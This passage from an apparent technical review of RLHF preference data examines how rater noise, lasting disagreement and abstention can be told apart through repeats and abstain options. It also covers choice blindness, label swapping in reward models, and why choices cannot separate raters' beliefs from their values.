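- α is the average of a, which is the share of non-binary responses.

Most interfaces force raters to choose A or B. Saravanan and colleagues assume that a rater with no preference then chooses as if by flipping a fair coin. The chance that a rater picks A is therefore the chance of preferring A plus half the chance of having no preference:

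P(picks A) = (1 − a + m) / 2 + a / 2 = (1 + m) / 2

The a cancels out. If each rater judges the pair once and anonymously, the share who pick A is the average of this formula over all raters, which is (1 + μ) / 2. An even split means μ is 0, and a 70/30 split means μ is 0.4. Neither τ nor α appears in the result, so two populations with the same μ produce the same data no matter how many raters take part.

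The table shows three populations that all split evenly.

| Population | μ | τ | α | Pick A when forced | Change their answer on a second forced choice | Abstain if they can |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two fixed camps | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone would rather abstain | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Wavering and wanting to abstain look alike in forced choices, even when raters answer the same question twice. A wavering rater finds both replies acceptable and prefers one at any given moment, perhaps a joke when relaxed and a plain answer when in a hurry. Raters who would rather abstain have no preference to report, for example because they are comparing two mathematical proofs they can't follow.

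A developer would want to treat the three populations differently. If everyone wavers, it's reasonable to collect more choices and average them. If there are two fixed camps, each might deserve its own kind of reply, and if raters can't judge a pair, they may need a better question. But given two of these populations, any test that uses only single forced choices will be wrong at least half the time on at least one of them, so it can't reliably beat a guess.

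Less even splits narrow the possibilities. Saravanan and colleagues prove that α can be anything up to 1 − |μ|, and τ anything up to 1 − α − μ². With a 70/30 split, every rater might prefer A 70% of the time, which makes τ 0, or 70% of raters might always prefer A and the rest always prefer B, which makes τ 0.84. It's also possible that 40% always prefer A while the other 60% have no preference. If 95% of raters pick A, τ can't exceed 0.19.

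Even the estimate of μ depends on assuming that raters without a preference are equally likely to pick either reply. Suppose 40% of raters have no preference and all click on the first reply, A, while the other 60% divide equally. Then 70% pick A, as if A were the clear favorite. Showing the replies in random order would fix this bias, but it wouldn't help if raters without a preference tend to pick the longer reply.

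### Asking the same rater twice

Developers can separate lasting disagreement from noise by asking some raters to judge the same pair again. A rater who picks A with probability p gives two different answers with probability 2p(1 − p). Since p is (1 + m) / 2, this equals (1 − m²) / 2. The average of m² over all raters is μ² + τ, because a variance is the average square minus the square of the average. The rate at which raters disagree with themselves is therefore

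within-rater disagreement = (1 − μ² − τ) / 2

Two different raters answer independently, and each picks A with an average probability of (1 + μ) / 2, so

between-rater disagreement = (1 − μ²) / 2

The rate at which two different raters disagree, minus the rate at which the same rater disagrees with their own earlier answer, equals τ / 2. If these rates are 50% and 20%, τ is 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6. If they are equal, τ is 0 and none of the disagreement on that pair lasts.

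Different populations of raters can produce the same τ of 0.6. Half the raters might pick A 88.7% of the time and the other half 11.3% of the time, or 30% might always pick A, 30% always pick B, and 40% choose at random. In both populations, two raters disagree 50% of the time, and raters asked twice change their answer 20% of the time. Even a third answer from each rater wouldn't distinguish the two populations. With four answers each, 62% of raters in the first population would answer the same way every time, compared with 65% in the second, so researchers would need a lot of data to see the difference.

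Estimating τ for one pair also takes many raters. If 100 people judge a pair twice and 20 change their answer, the standard error of the within-rater disagreement rate is 4 percentage points, which translates to an error of about 0.08 in τ. Estimating the average τ over a whole dataset is easier because researchers can average the within-rater and between-rater rates over many pairs.

Saravanan and colleagues identify a bias in one way of estimating τ and give a correction for it. The method codes A as 1 and B as −1, multiplies each rater's two answers together, averages the products, and subtracts the square of the estimated μ. Squaring a noisy estimate gives too large a result on average, so the method underestimates τ by an average of (1 − μ²) / n, where n is the number of single answers used to estimate μ. With five answers on an evenly split pair, this bias is 0.2.

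The formula also assumes that, given a rater's stable tendencies, the second answer is independent of the first. This fails when raters remember their first answer. Suppose everyone wavers, but half the raters remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. Within-rater disagreement falls from 50% to 25%, and the formula gives τ = 0.5 when the true value is 0. A longer gap between the two judgements reduces this problem but also gives people time to change their minds. The next section covers how often real raters contradict themselves.

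### Letting raters abstain

An abstain option measures α directly, as the share of raters who use it. It also gives μ without the fair-coin assumption, because μ is then the share who prefer A minus the share who prefer B. But it can't measure τ on its own. A population of wavering raters and a population divided into firm camps would both still split evenly between A and B, because neither kind of rater would abstain.

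Repeats and an abstain option therefore provide different information. In the example with τ = 0.6, repeats only narrow α to between 0 and 0.4, because the 40% of raters who seemed to choose at random might have been wavering or might have had no preference. If 40% of raters abstain when they can, the forced answers that changed came from raters with no preference, whereas if nobody abstains, they came from raters whose preferences vary.

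A single abstain button still combines different reasons for abstaining. Someone may think that two recipes are equally good, while someone else may be unable to compare a kind reply with a more accurate one, without thinking them equal. Saravanan and colleagues show that separate buttons for ties and for incomparable replies would measure the share of each. Asking raters twice with an abstain option would show whether the same people keep abstaining. If 40% of raters always abstain and the rest never do, everyone who abstains the first time will abstain again, whereas if every rater abstains 40% of the time, only 40% of those who abstain the first time will do so again. Both results depend on people using the buttons as intended, and some raters may abstain just to finish sooner.

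Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic data. They simulated 360 pairs of three kinds: mostly noise, mostly persistent disagreement, and many non-binary responses. All three kinds had the same set of μ values, so single forced choices couldn't distinguish them. With repeats alone, the methods identified the pairs with persistent disagreement but couldn't tell the other two kinds apart. With an abstain option alone, they identified the pairs with many non-binary responses but couldn't tell noise from persistent disagreement. They needed both repeats and an abstain option to identify all three kinds. The simulated raters behaved exactly as the model assumes, so these tests confirm the mathematics but provide no evidence about people.

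### Learning a population's preferences from one choice each

τ describes one pair at a time. To design replies for a mixed population, a developer would also want to know which preferences people hold and how many people hold each. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, studied whether one choice per rater can provide this. They assume that each rater scores a reply by a weighted sum of known features, such as brevity, and chooses between replies by the Bradley–Terry formula. The aim is to learn how the weights are distributed across raters.

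Choices between two replies can't identify the distribution of raters' weights. Suppose half the raters put a weight of 2 on brevity and the other half put −2. If the first group picks A with probability σ(x), the second picks it with probability σ(−x), which is 1 − σ(x). The average is 50% on every pair, the same as if nobody cared about brevity.

The problem also arises when a population divides unequally. If 60% of raters like brevity and 40% dislike it just as strongly, their opposing choices partly cancel out, and the pooled choices are the same as in a population where 20% like brevity and 80% choose at random. Dumoulin and colleagues could separate their simulated coffee drinkers because the two did not have exactly opposite scores. If they had, lukewarm coffee would have won only half of its comparisons.

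Chidambaram and colleagues address this by asking each rater to choose the best of three replies. Suppose a short, a medium and a long reply have brevity scores of 1, 0 and −1. A rater who gives brevity a weight of 2 picks the short reply 86.7% of the time, the medium one 11.7% and the long one 1.6%. For a rater with a weight of −2, the percentages for the short and long replies are swapped. In the evenly divided population, 44.1% of raters pick the short reply, 44.1% the long one and 11.7% the medium one, whereas each reply would get a third of the choices if nobody cared about brevity.

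The general result comes from a 2012 theorem in econometrics. With unlimited raters, one choice among three or more options identifies the whole distribution of weights under the following conditions:

- Extreme weights are rare enough, as they are in a normal distribution.
- The features vary continuously in every direction around zero, so the data include many small differences between replies.
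- The replies a rater sees don't depend on that rater's weights. This condition could fail in datasets like PRISM, where people write their own prompts.

Chidambaram and colleagues also show that many varied comparisons, each between two replies, can identify a single rater's weights. The number of comparisons needed grows with the number of features, and a realistic reward model has very many features.

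The test of the remedy used simulated raters, each with one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each rater made one choice between phrases such as "act wild and crazy". An EM procedure estimated how likely each rater was to belong to each type and trained a separate language model for each type. The table shows the percentage of choices that the best-matching model predicted correctly.

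| Training method | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| Separate models, choices between two | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| Separate models, choices among three | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
| Separate models, personality known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Choices among three replies helped with the opposed personalities, but the models remained far less accurate than those trained with each rater's personality known. Part of the gain may arise because picking one reply out of three usually provides more information than picking one out of two.

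A single choice among three replies also can't show whether a preference lasts. Suppose every rater is in the mood for brevity half the time and length the other half. Their single choices would then split 44.1%, 11.7% and 44.1%, the same as in the population with two fixed camps. The theorem identifies the weights people apply when they choose, so researchers would still need repeated choices from the same people to find out whether those weights last.

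### How many repeats are enough?

Some developers only need to know which reply is better on average. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that a single language model serving several types of user should aim for the highest average reward across the types. They show that DPO doesn't achieve this with anonymous choices, which can't in general reveal the average, as the previous section explained. They find that even minimal information about the raters can improve training. With full feedback from every type, training converges to the best policy as the data grow.

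Repeated judgments are one way to get this information. If each rater judged the pair many times, we could convert that rater's choice rate p into a difference in utility, log(p / (1 − p)) / β, and average the differences across raters. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) calculates how many repeats it takes to rank language models correctly by average utility.

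The obvious method estimates each rater's difference in utility, limits it to the range that utilities allow, and averages the results. If the true difference is already at the top of the range, noise can lower the estimate but not raise it, so estimates are too low on average. Adding raters doesn't remove this bias, because every estimate is off in the same direction. The number of repeats needed from each rater grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the smallest difference in average utility that the ranking has to get right. Making Δ ten times smaller therefore takes about a hundred times as many repeats.

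A different estimate reduces this bias. If a rater picks A in W out of d repeats, Aiyer and Shao estimate the difference as

(H_W − H_{d−W}) / β, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0

For a rater with β = 1 who picks A four times out of five, this gives 2.083 − 1 = 1.083. If the rater picks A all five times, it gives 2.283, while the formula based on p would give infinity. The average of this estimate equals the sum of the first d terms of an infinite series that adds up to the true difference. If the true difference is 1 and β is 1, the average estimate is 0.93 with five repeats and 0.99 with ten.

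With this method, the number of repeats grows only with log(1/Δ), so each tenfold reduction in Δ adds roughly the same number of repeats. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate. A randomised version of their method usually needs only a few repeats and occasionally uses many, so the average number per rater doesn't grow as Δ shrinks.

These growth rates don't show how a rater's consistency affects the estimate. With β = 5 and a true difference of 1, the average estimate after ten repeats is only 0.57. Such a rater picks A nearly every time, which makes it hard to tell a strong preference from a very strong one. Aiyer and Shao also assume that β is known and the same for everyone. As explained earlier, choices reveal only the product of β and the difference in utility, so their method needs this assumption to separate the two.

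Repeats are also hard to collect. Aiyer and Shao cite an early dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two language models. It has 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes per user, even counting votes on different prompts.

### False beliefs recur too

Lasting differences between raters can have causes other than values. Saravanan and colleagues note that τ may also reflect raters using different criteria or reading the task differently. False beliefs can also cause lasting differences. In the drug example from the first section, one rater might reject the recommendation because she wrongly believes that the drug often causes strokes. Another might know the real risk and reject it because he considers even a small chance of harm unacceptable. Both would probably reject it again next month, and neither would abstain, because both have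 a clear preference.

Repeated judgements therefore separate noise from beliefs and values, but they can't show whether a disagreement comes from beliefs or from values. A population that divides over whether the drug is safe can have the same μ, τ and α as one that divides over how much risk is acceptable. The formula also counts some carelessness as persistent disagreement, because a rater who skims and always picks the longer reply will choose the same reply the second time.

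The formula can also make the opposite mistake. If the rater who fears strokes changes her answer because she read the drug's safety leaflet between the two judgements and corrected a false belief, the formula counts the change as noise.

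## How stable are raters' answers in practice?

Raters contradict themselves often enough to affect training data, though the measured rate depends on the question and on how researchers count. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many of the answers raters give for RLHF express no preference at all. They start from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were often barely related. Survey researchers call an answer with no opinion behind it a *non-attitude*. People may give one to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant. At other times people consider the question but form a preference on the spot from whatever they notice, so a change of wording can change their answer.

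### Different scores from the same rater

Ghafouri and colleagues checked how often raters contradicted themselves in PRISM, whose raters score replies, and PluriHarms, whose 100 raters score how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. They paired items with similar prompts that the same person had scored and counted a gap of 15 points or more as inconsistent. PluriHarms raters were inconsistent on 36% of these pairs. But in four of the seven PluriHarms prompt pairs, the researchers themselves judged one prompt more harmful than the other, so some of the gaps may be reasonable. For PRISM, they report an inconsistency rate of 20% in their main results and 55% in a check that used many more pairs, so the true rate is unclear.

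They then examined 44 PRISM cases in which one person scored the same model's identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One rater saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as confusion or inattention, and one as a real but unsettled view.

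These numbers don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the cases for their inconsistency. They also inferred the causes from the content. If they couldn't think of a preference that someone might hold about an exchange, they usually called the scores non-attitudes, and all 18 greetings and similar pleasantries went into that category. They didn't require the earlier conversation to match either, so "You're welcome!" might reasonably get a lower score after bad advice than after good advice.

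PluriHarms has no exact repeats, but it includes three pairs of prompts that the researchers consider the same request in different words. A rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of these comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and "rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms". The same rater gave 0 to a request for a plan to maximise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

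Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to surface wording, but some of the inconsistency may come from raters' uncertain beliefs about the facts. The first reactor prompt averaged 79.6 across raters and the second 64.7, whereas random answers would have made the two averages similar. Raters seem to have thought the first request more dangerous, perhaps because maximising power sounds like ordinary engineering to someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor. Large gaps were much rarer, at 5%, for a pair of questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, which requires no technical knowledge.

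### Removing the inconsistent raters

The best-known results from Ghafouri and colleagues use a different measure, which doesn't involve repeated or reworded questions. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For every rater who had scored at least five prompts in a theme, they calculated

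inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores

Each random set contains as many scores as the theme. A ratio near 0 means the rater gave everything in the theme a similar score, and a ratio of 1 means the scores were no more alike than those in a random set.

Raters with ratios below the median scored prompts 13.19 points higher, on average, than raters above it. Ghafouri and colleagues also simulated votes by five raters at a time, counting a prompt as harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. They report that removing the inconsistent raters changed the majority label on 18.6% of prompts. Their more detailed account gives only counts, with the label changing on 17 prompts when all five voters came from the more consistent half and on 11 when all five came from the less consistent half. Drawing voters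 from a random half of the raters would also change the result of some close votes, so that would be the natural baseline for these figures.

They describe the 13 points as the shift in mean ratings from removing inconsistent raters, but it is the difference between the mean ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters. If both halves gave the same number of scores, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about 6.6 points.

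The ratio is also higher for people who see differences within a theme. Suppose two raters score five prompts about weapons, ranging from mild to extreme, and five harmless prompts. The first gives every weapons prompt 90 and every harmless one 10. The second gives the weapons prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and every harmless one 10. The first rater's ratio is 0 and the second's is slightly above 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues would interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Yet each rater might repeat their own scores a month later. The first rater's average is also higher, at 50 against 30, so the link between consistency and strictness could arise even if all raters gave the same answers every time.

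### Raters who don't notice a swap

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters would notice a change to their recorded choice. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF. After half of the choices, a new page showed a single reply, told the rater they had selected it, and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page showed the reply the rater had rejected.

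The raters noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Psychologists call the failure to notice a swap *choice blindness*. In the original 2005 experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed 13% of swaps as they happened.

Wu altered the page after the choice and never asked anyone to choose again, so the experiment doesn't measure how often raters would change their answers or show that 91% of the choices were meaningless. Some raters may also have noticed the swap without objecting. In 69 cases, the rater's written reason fitted the reply they had originally chosen, which suggests that they remembered what they liked about it. In 42 cases it fitted the swapped reply, and in 71 it was too vague to match to either. One rater who had chosen a longer explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star" then praised the rejected reply as "specific and accurate".

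In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of the pairs. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the two replies' scores for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters, halving the gap took about 33%. Accuracy on untouched pairs changed much less. The table gives the results for the smaller model, including how often it ranked a test pair differently from a model trained on the original labels.

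| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Test pairs ranked differently |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% |

Accuracy holds up because it depends only on which reply has the higher score. Suppose raters choose A 80% of the time, which means a score gap of 1.39 in the Bradley–Terry model. Swapping a random 20% of the labels reduces A's share to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% and the gap to 0.75. A still has the higher score, so accuracy stays the same.

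Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes that cancel out. The figures imply that when 10% of labels were swapped, about 6.1% of test pairs went from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right.

To see whether this matters in use, Wu had the reward models trained on swapped labels pick the best of up to 64 replies, then scored their picks with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were swapped, and disappeared at 50%, where the labels are random. Swapping labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps harmed the small model's rankings about twice as much as swapping a random 30%. Wu argues that choice blindness is most likely on such close pairs, but the evidence comes from language models acting as judges. The human experiment doesn't show what share of real labels is wrong, so we don't know which swap rate best matches existing datasets.

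### Estimating each rater's usual answer

Researchers had already used repeated labels to separate wavering from lasting disagreement before these studies. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, define a rater's *primary label* as the one they would give most often if they could label the same item many times without remembering their earlier answers. If a rater departs from it with probability p, the rate of self-disagreement r is 2p(1 − p), as the previous section explained, so

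p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Gordon and colleagues applied this to 1.8 million online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The data contained about 100,000 repeated labels, too few to estimate p for every rater and comment, so they pooled comments with similar shares of toxic labels. When that share was 55% to 60%, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives a p of 17.6%.

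They then corrected the split between raters. If a share q of raters has "toxic" as their primary label, the share who say "toxic" on one occasion is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. For a comment that 60% of raters called toxic, solving for q gives about 65%, which still leaves a large minority of about 35%.

This sharply lowered the scores of toxicity classifiers. The scores are ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one. A trained classifier scored 0.973 against majority labels but 0.726 against the estimated primary labels. A perfect predictor of the majority label scored only 0.734 against the primary labels and 0.697 against the raw individual labels, so removing the estimated wavering closed little of the gap to a perfect score of 1. Most of that gap appears to come from lasting disagreement between raters.

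To check the method's estimate, Gordon and colleagues took comments that the same person had labelled at least three times. Those raters departed from their usual answer 10.1% of the time, close to the estimated 11.2%. However, the method treats someone who would call a comment toxic 55% of the time the same as someone who always would. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who wavers may not be making a mistake and might accept either label.

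### Repeated moral choices

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) designed the study in *Moral Change or Noise?* to measure wavering. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, making 60 comparisons in each of up to five sessions over a period of up to two weeks. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their details shuffled. The analysis covers 404 people who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions.

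On average, participants departed from their own most common answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone who flipped a coin for six answers would average 34%, so even the least stable comparisons were much more consistent than chance. The rates may differ when people compare replies from a language model, where the stakes usually seem lower.

Answers were most stable when nearly every detail favored the same patient. They were less stable when the details conflicted and when people took longer to decide. Skimming alone can't easily explain the instability of the slower answers. For 153 participants, both their answers and the weights they seemed to give the patients' details were unstable. Models fitted to each of these people's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than models of the 147 most stable participants.

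Some of the other participants relied on fewer details as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered to them. A developer would want to ignore the change in the first case and learn from it in the second, but the choices look the same in both cases.

### Does wavering mean having no preference?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain why raters are inconsistent. They say that inconsistency persists among raters who pass attention checks and answer clear-cut items consistently, and that it varies with wording and content. A rater who passes a check may still read other items carelessly, but the results of Keswani and colleagues also suggest that inattention isn't the whole explanation.

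A rater with firm values can still waver because they are unsure of the facts. In the drug example, a rater who thinks the harm is three times as bad as the benefit is good should prefer the recommendation only if the chance that the drug is safe exceeds 75%. If their estimate of that chance drifts between 70% and 80%, their preferred reply changes. Conflicting values can also make a person waver. Someone who cares about both how long a patient has waited for a transplant and how many years it would add to the patient's life may weigh the two differently from day to day.

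Ghafouri and colleagues accept part of this point. They say a rater who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight. For constructed preferences, they mainly recommend better questions and caution, although they suggest developers could also drop or give less weight to answers on items whose scores change with the wording. But they concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical behavior, so developers can't tell from inconsistent scores which answers to exclude.

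Excluding whole raters can also leave some views underrepresented. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters judged prompts less harmful, so removing them leaves fewer lenient judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics and political views did little to predict who was inconsistent, so the filter is less likely to exclude a particular social group disproportionately. It can still remove an opinion that people in every group hold. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting improves the resulting reward models.

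Their cheapest proposal is to repeat 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. At 5%, this would add $250 to a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, but that gives only a rough estimate of how often a rater contradicts themselves. A rater who does so on 20% of 20 repeats could easily have a true rate of 10% or 30%, so a strict cut-off would exclude some raters by chance.

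Repeating questions would also not show why raters' answers change. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons. Wu's experiment suggests that these reasons can be unreliable, since in 42 of 200 cases people gave reasons that fitted a reply they had rejected moments earlier.

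## Why can different beliefs and different values produce the same choices?

Expected utility multiplies each belief by a value. If one goes up and the other goes down to match, the product stays the same, and so do the rater's choices. Even if a rater answered unlimited questions carefully and consistently, a developer could measure the strength of every preference exactly and still not know what the rater believed.

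### Trading a belief for a value

Let s stand for a possible state of the world, such as "the drug is safe". Let p(s) be the rater's probability for that state, and let u(a, s) be how good reply a is if s is true. The expected utility of the reply is

p(s₁) × u(a, s₁) + p(s₂) × u(a, s₂) + …

A second rater could hold any other set of probabilities q(s), none of them zero, and have utilities u(a, s) × p(s) / q(s) instead of u(a, s). Multiplying each of these utilities by q(s) gives p(s) × u(a, s), the same term as before. Each reply therefore keeps its expected utility, and the second rater makes every choice exactly as often as the first.

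In the drug example, reply A recommends the drug and is worth 1 if the drug is safe and −L if it is harmful. Reply B advises against the drug and is worth 0. For the original rater, with p = 0.5 and L = 3, the two terms for A are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5. Someone who gives the drug a 25% chance of being safe has the same two terms if they value a sound recommendation at 2 and a harmful one at −2. With the value of a sound recommendation fixed at 1, as in the example, this second person has L = 1 and β = 2.

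Choices between a single pair of replies are consistent with even more combinations of beliefs and values. Each of the four raters in the table chooses A over B 26.9% of the time. Reply C tells the user to first take a test that will rule out the drug if it is harmful. Ignoring the inconvenience of the test, C is worth 1 if the drug is safe and 0 if it is harmful.

| Rater | p | L | β | Picks A over B | Picks C over B | Picks A over C |
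|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 26.9% | 62.2% | 18.2% |
| Second | 0.25 | 5/3 | 1 | 26.9% | 56.2% | 22.3% |
| Third | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 26.9% | 56.2% | 22.3% |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 26.9% | 62.2% | 18.2% |

Reply C distinguishes the first rater from the second, but not the first from the fourth or the second from the third, even though the raters in each of those last two pairs disagree about whether the drug is safe. Other replies won't help, because the exchange works for every reply at once.

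The choices do determine how heavily each state counts. The benefit has a weight of β × p and the harm a weight of β × (1 − p) × L, which come to 0.5 and 1.5 for the first and fourth raters and 0.25 and 1.25 for the other two. The developer therefore has only two numbers for each rater from which to work out β, p and L. For the first rater, the harm counts three times as much as the benefit, and any p between 0 and 1 can produce that ratio if L = 3 × p / (1 − p). The first rater's choices would fit perfectly if the rater were 90% sure that the drug is safe and thought the harm 27 times as bad as the benefit is good, or if the rater were only 10% sure and thought the harm a third as bad as the benefit is good.

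The two raters would want different things if they knew the facts. Suppose the drug is safe for 80% of users. With L = 3, recommending it has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the first rater would want the recommendation. With L = 27, the expected utility is −4.6, so the second rater would not. A developer who hopes to give people the replies they would choose if well informed would therefore have to recommend the drug to one rater and not the other, even though their records are identical.

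Mononen, in *State Dependent Utility and Ambiguity*, describes the same difficulty for a government that wants more people to wear seat belts. It should pay for a better design if people find the belts uncomfortable, but for an information campaign if they think that only reckless drivers crash. Records of who wears a belt don't show which one it should pay for.

### What Savage's bets assume

The statistician Leonard Savage published the classic method of deriving beliefs from choices in 1954, and it uses bets. For example, a rater could choose between a bet that pays $10 if the drug is safe and one that pays $10 if it is harmful. The prize is the same, so a rater who prefers the first bet presumably thinks the drug is more likely to be safe than not.

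If raters sometimes waver, we can find p from two choice rates. Suppose the prize is worth v in either state. The log-odds of choosing the "safe" bet over the "harmful" one are then β × v × (2p − 1), and the log-odds of choosing the prize for certain over nothing are β × v. If the second rater in the table takes the prize over nothing 98.2% of the time (log-odds of 4) and the "safe" bet over the "harmful" one 11.9% of the time (log-odds of −2), then 2p − 1 = −2/4, so p = 0.25. The third rater would choose each bet half the time, so p = 0.5. Once we know p, we can calculate L from the weights in the table and tell the two raters apart.

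All of this assumes that $10 is worth the same whether the drug is safe or harmful. Economists call a person's utility *state-dependent* when the value of an outcome varies with the state in which it occurs. Robert Aumann raised this problem in a private letter, published in 1987 as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*. In his example, a man's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure or kill her. Someone wants to learn from the man's bets how likely he thinks she is to survive, but money may be worth a different amount to him if she dies.

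In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) describes four ways the husband might react to his wife's death. Two of them violate Savage's conditions in ways an observer would notice. In the first, the husband would become more cautious, so that x dollars are worth x to him if she lives but √x if she dies. Say he gives a 50% chance to her death and a 10% chance to her living and also recovering quickly. For a $100 prize he would rather bet on the quick recovery, since 0.1 × 100 = 10 beats 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a $9 prize he would rather bet on her death, since 0.5 × √9 = 1.5 beats 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. This violates Savage's requirement that the size of the prize should not change which event a person prefers to bet on. In the second, the husband would renounce the world if she died and prefer less money to more. An observer would notice because he would turn down a free bet on her death.

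The other two reactions satisfy all of Savage's conditions, but his method still gets the husband's beliefs wrong. If the husband would enjoy money half as much after his wife's death, and thinks she is equally likely to live or die, he will bet like a man who enjoys money equally in both cases and thinks she has a two-thirds chance of surviving. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he would never pay for a bet on it, and Savage's method implies that he is certain she will live. Similarly, if the harmful state has no influence on a rater's choices, the rater may think the drug can't do harm or may not care if it does.

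We can check whether a person's preferences fit the assumption that money is worth the same to them in every state, but the assumption could still be false even if they do. For this reason, *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* calls the claim that Savage's probabilities are the person's actual beliefs "untestable."

Savage's answer was to describe the outcomes more finely, so that "$50 and she has died" and "$50 and she has lived" count as different outcomes. This removes the conflict with his conditions, but Baccelli points out that the person must then rank impossible options, such as one that delivers "$50 and she has lived" even if she dies. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) quotes his reply: "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along."

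### Why a choice between replies is not a bet

Ordinary preference data resemble Savage's bets even less than the husband's wagers do. A reply's value depends on the fact the rater is unsure about. Reply A, for example, produces a benefit if the drug is safe and an injury if it is not. To use Savage's method, a developer would need another reply that produces the same benefit when the drug is harmful, and no honest medical answer does that.

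Choosing between two replies is most like betting when they contradict each other on a plain matter of fact, such as the two that named different presidents of South Africa. A rater who cares only about accuracy is in effect betting on one of the names. But to infer a belief from that choice, a developer has to assume that being right matters equally whichever name is correct, and that the replies don't differ in anything else the rater cares about. The first assumption seems harmless for presidents but much less so for medicines, where correctly warning someone off a poison may matter far more than correctly recommending a mild painkiller. The second may not hold even for the presidents, because one of those replies was also longer and more careful.

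Economists have looked for other ways to separate beliefs from values. Jacques Drèze, who had worked on the problem since the 1960s, writes in *Subjective expected utility with state-dependent but action/observation-independent preferences* (2015) that for probabilities and scales of utility "only their products matter to decisions". One of his approaches uses people who can influence the event, like an archer betting on his own shots. This approach doesn't apply to raters' choices between replies, because a rater can't make a drug safer by picking a reply.

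Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, tried to find both probabilities and utilities without assuming how preferences in one state relate to those in another. In the version that Baccelli describes, the person also ranks hypothetical lotteries, with stated chances, over combinations such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". The person's own beliefs don't affect these rankings, so the rankings reveal only the utilities. Dividing the utilities out of the person's ordinary choices then gives the beliefs. However, ranking the lotteries means comparing prospects under different beliefs, and nobody actually chooses between beliefs. Baccelli accepts this and argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond actual choices.

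Mononen argues that choices are sometimes enough to separate beliefs from values. He shows that the exchange between the two relies on expected utility being a simple weighted sum, which he calls a "knife-edge case". For example, someone buying health insurance may have no idea how likely an injury is and judge each policy by its worst case. They buy cover up to the point where being injured and being healthy are equally good, so the amount they buy shows how utility in one state compares with utility in the other. Halving one state's utilities would change which case was worst, and so would change the purchase. This result gives some hope of separating beliefs from values, but only for people who are unsure of their own probabilities and choose in the way the model says. It also requires finely graded choices, such as amounts of insurance. In this extreme case, the choices reveal only the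 belief that any probability is possible. The models of raters in the earlier sections all use a weighted sum or a single score, so the exchange fully applies to them.

### Any behaviour fits any values

All of these economists assume some rule by which people turn beliefs and values into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They consider AI systems that learn what people want by watching what they do. Such a system has to infer a reward function, which measures how good each action is for the person, and what they call a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's biases, slips and false beliefs.

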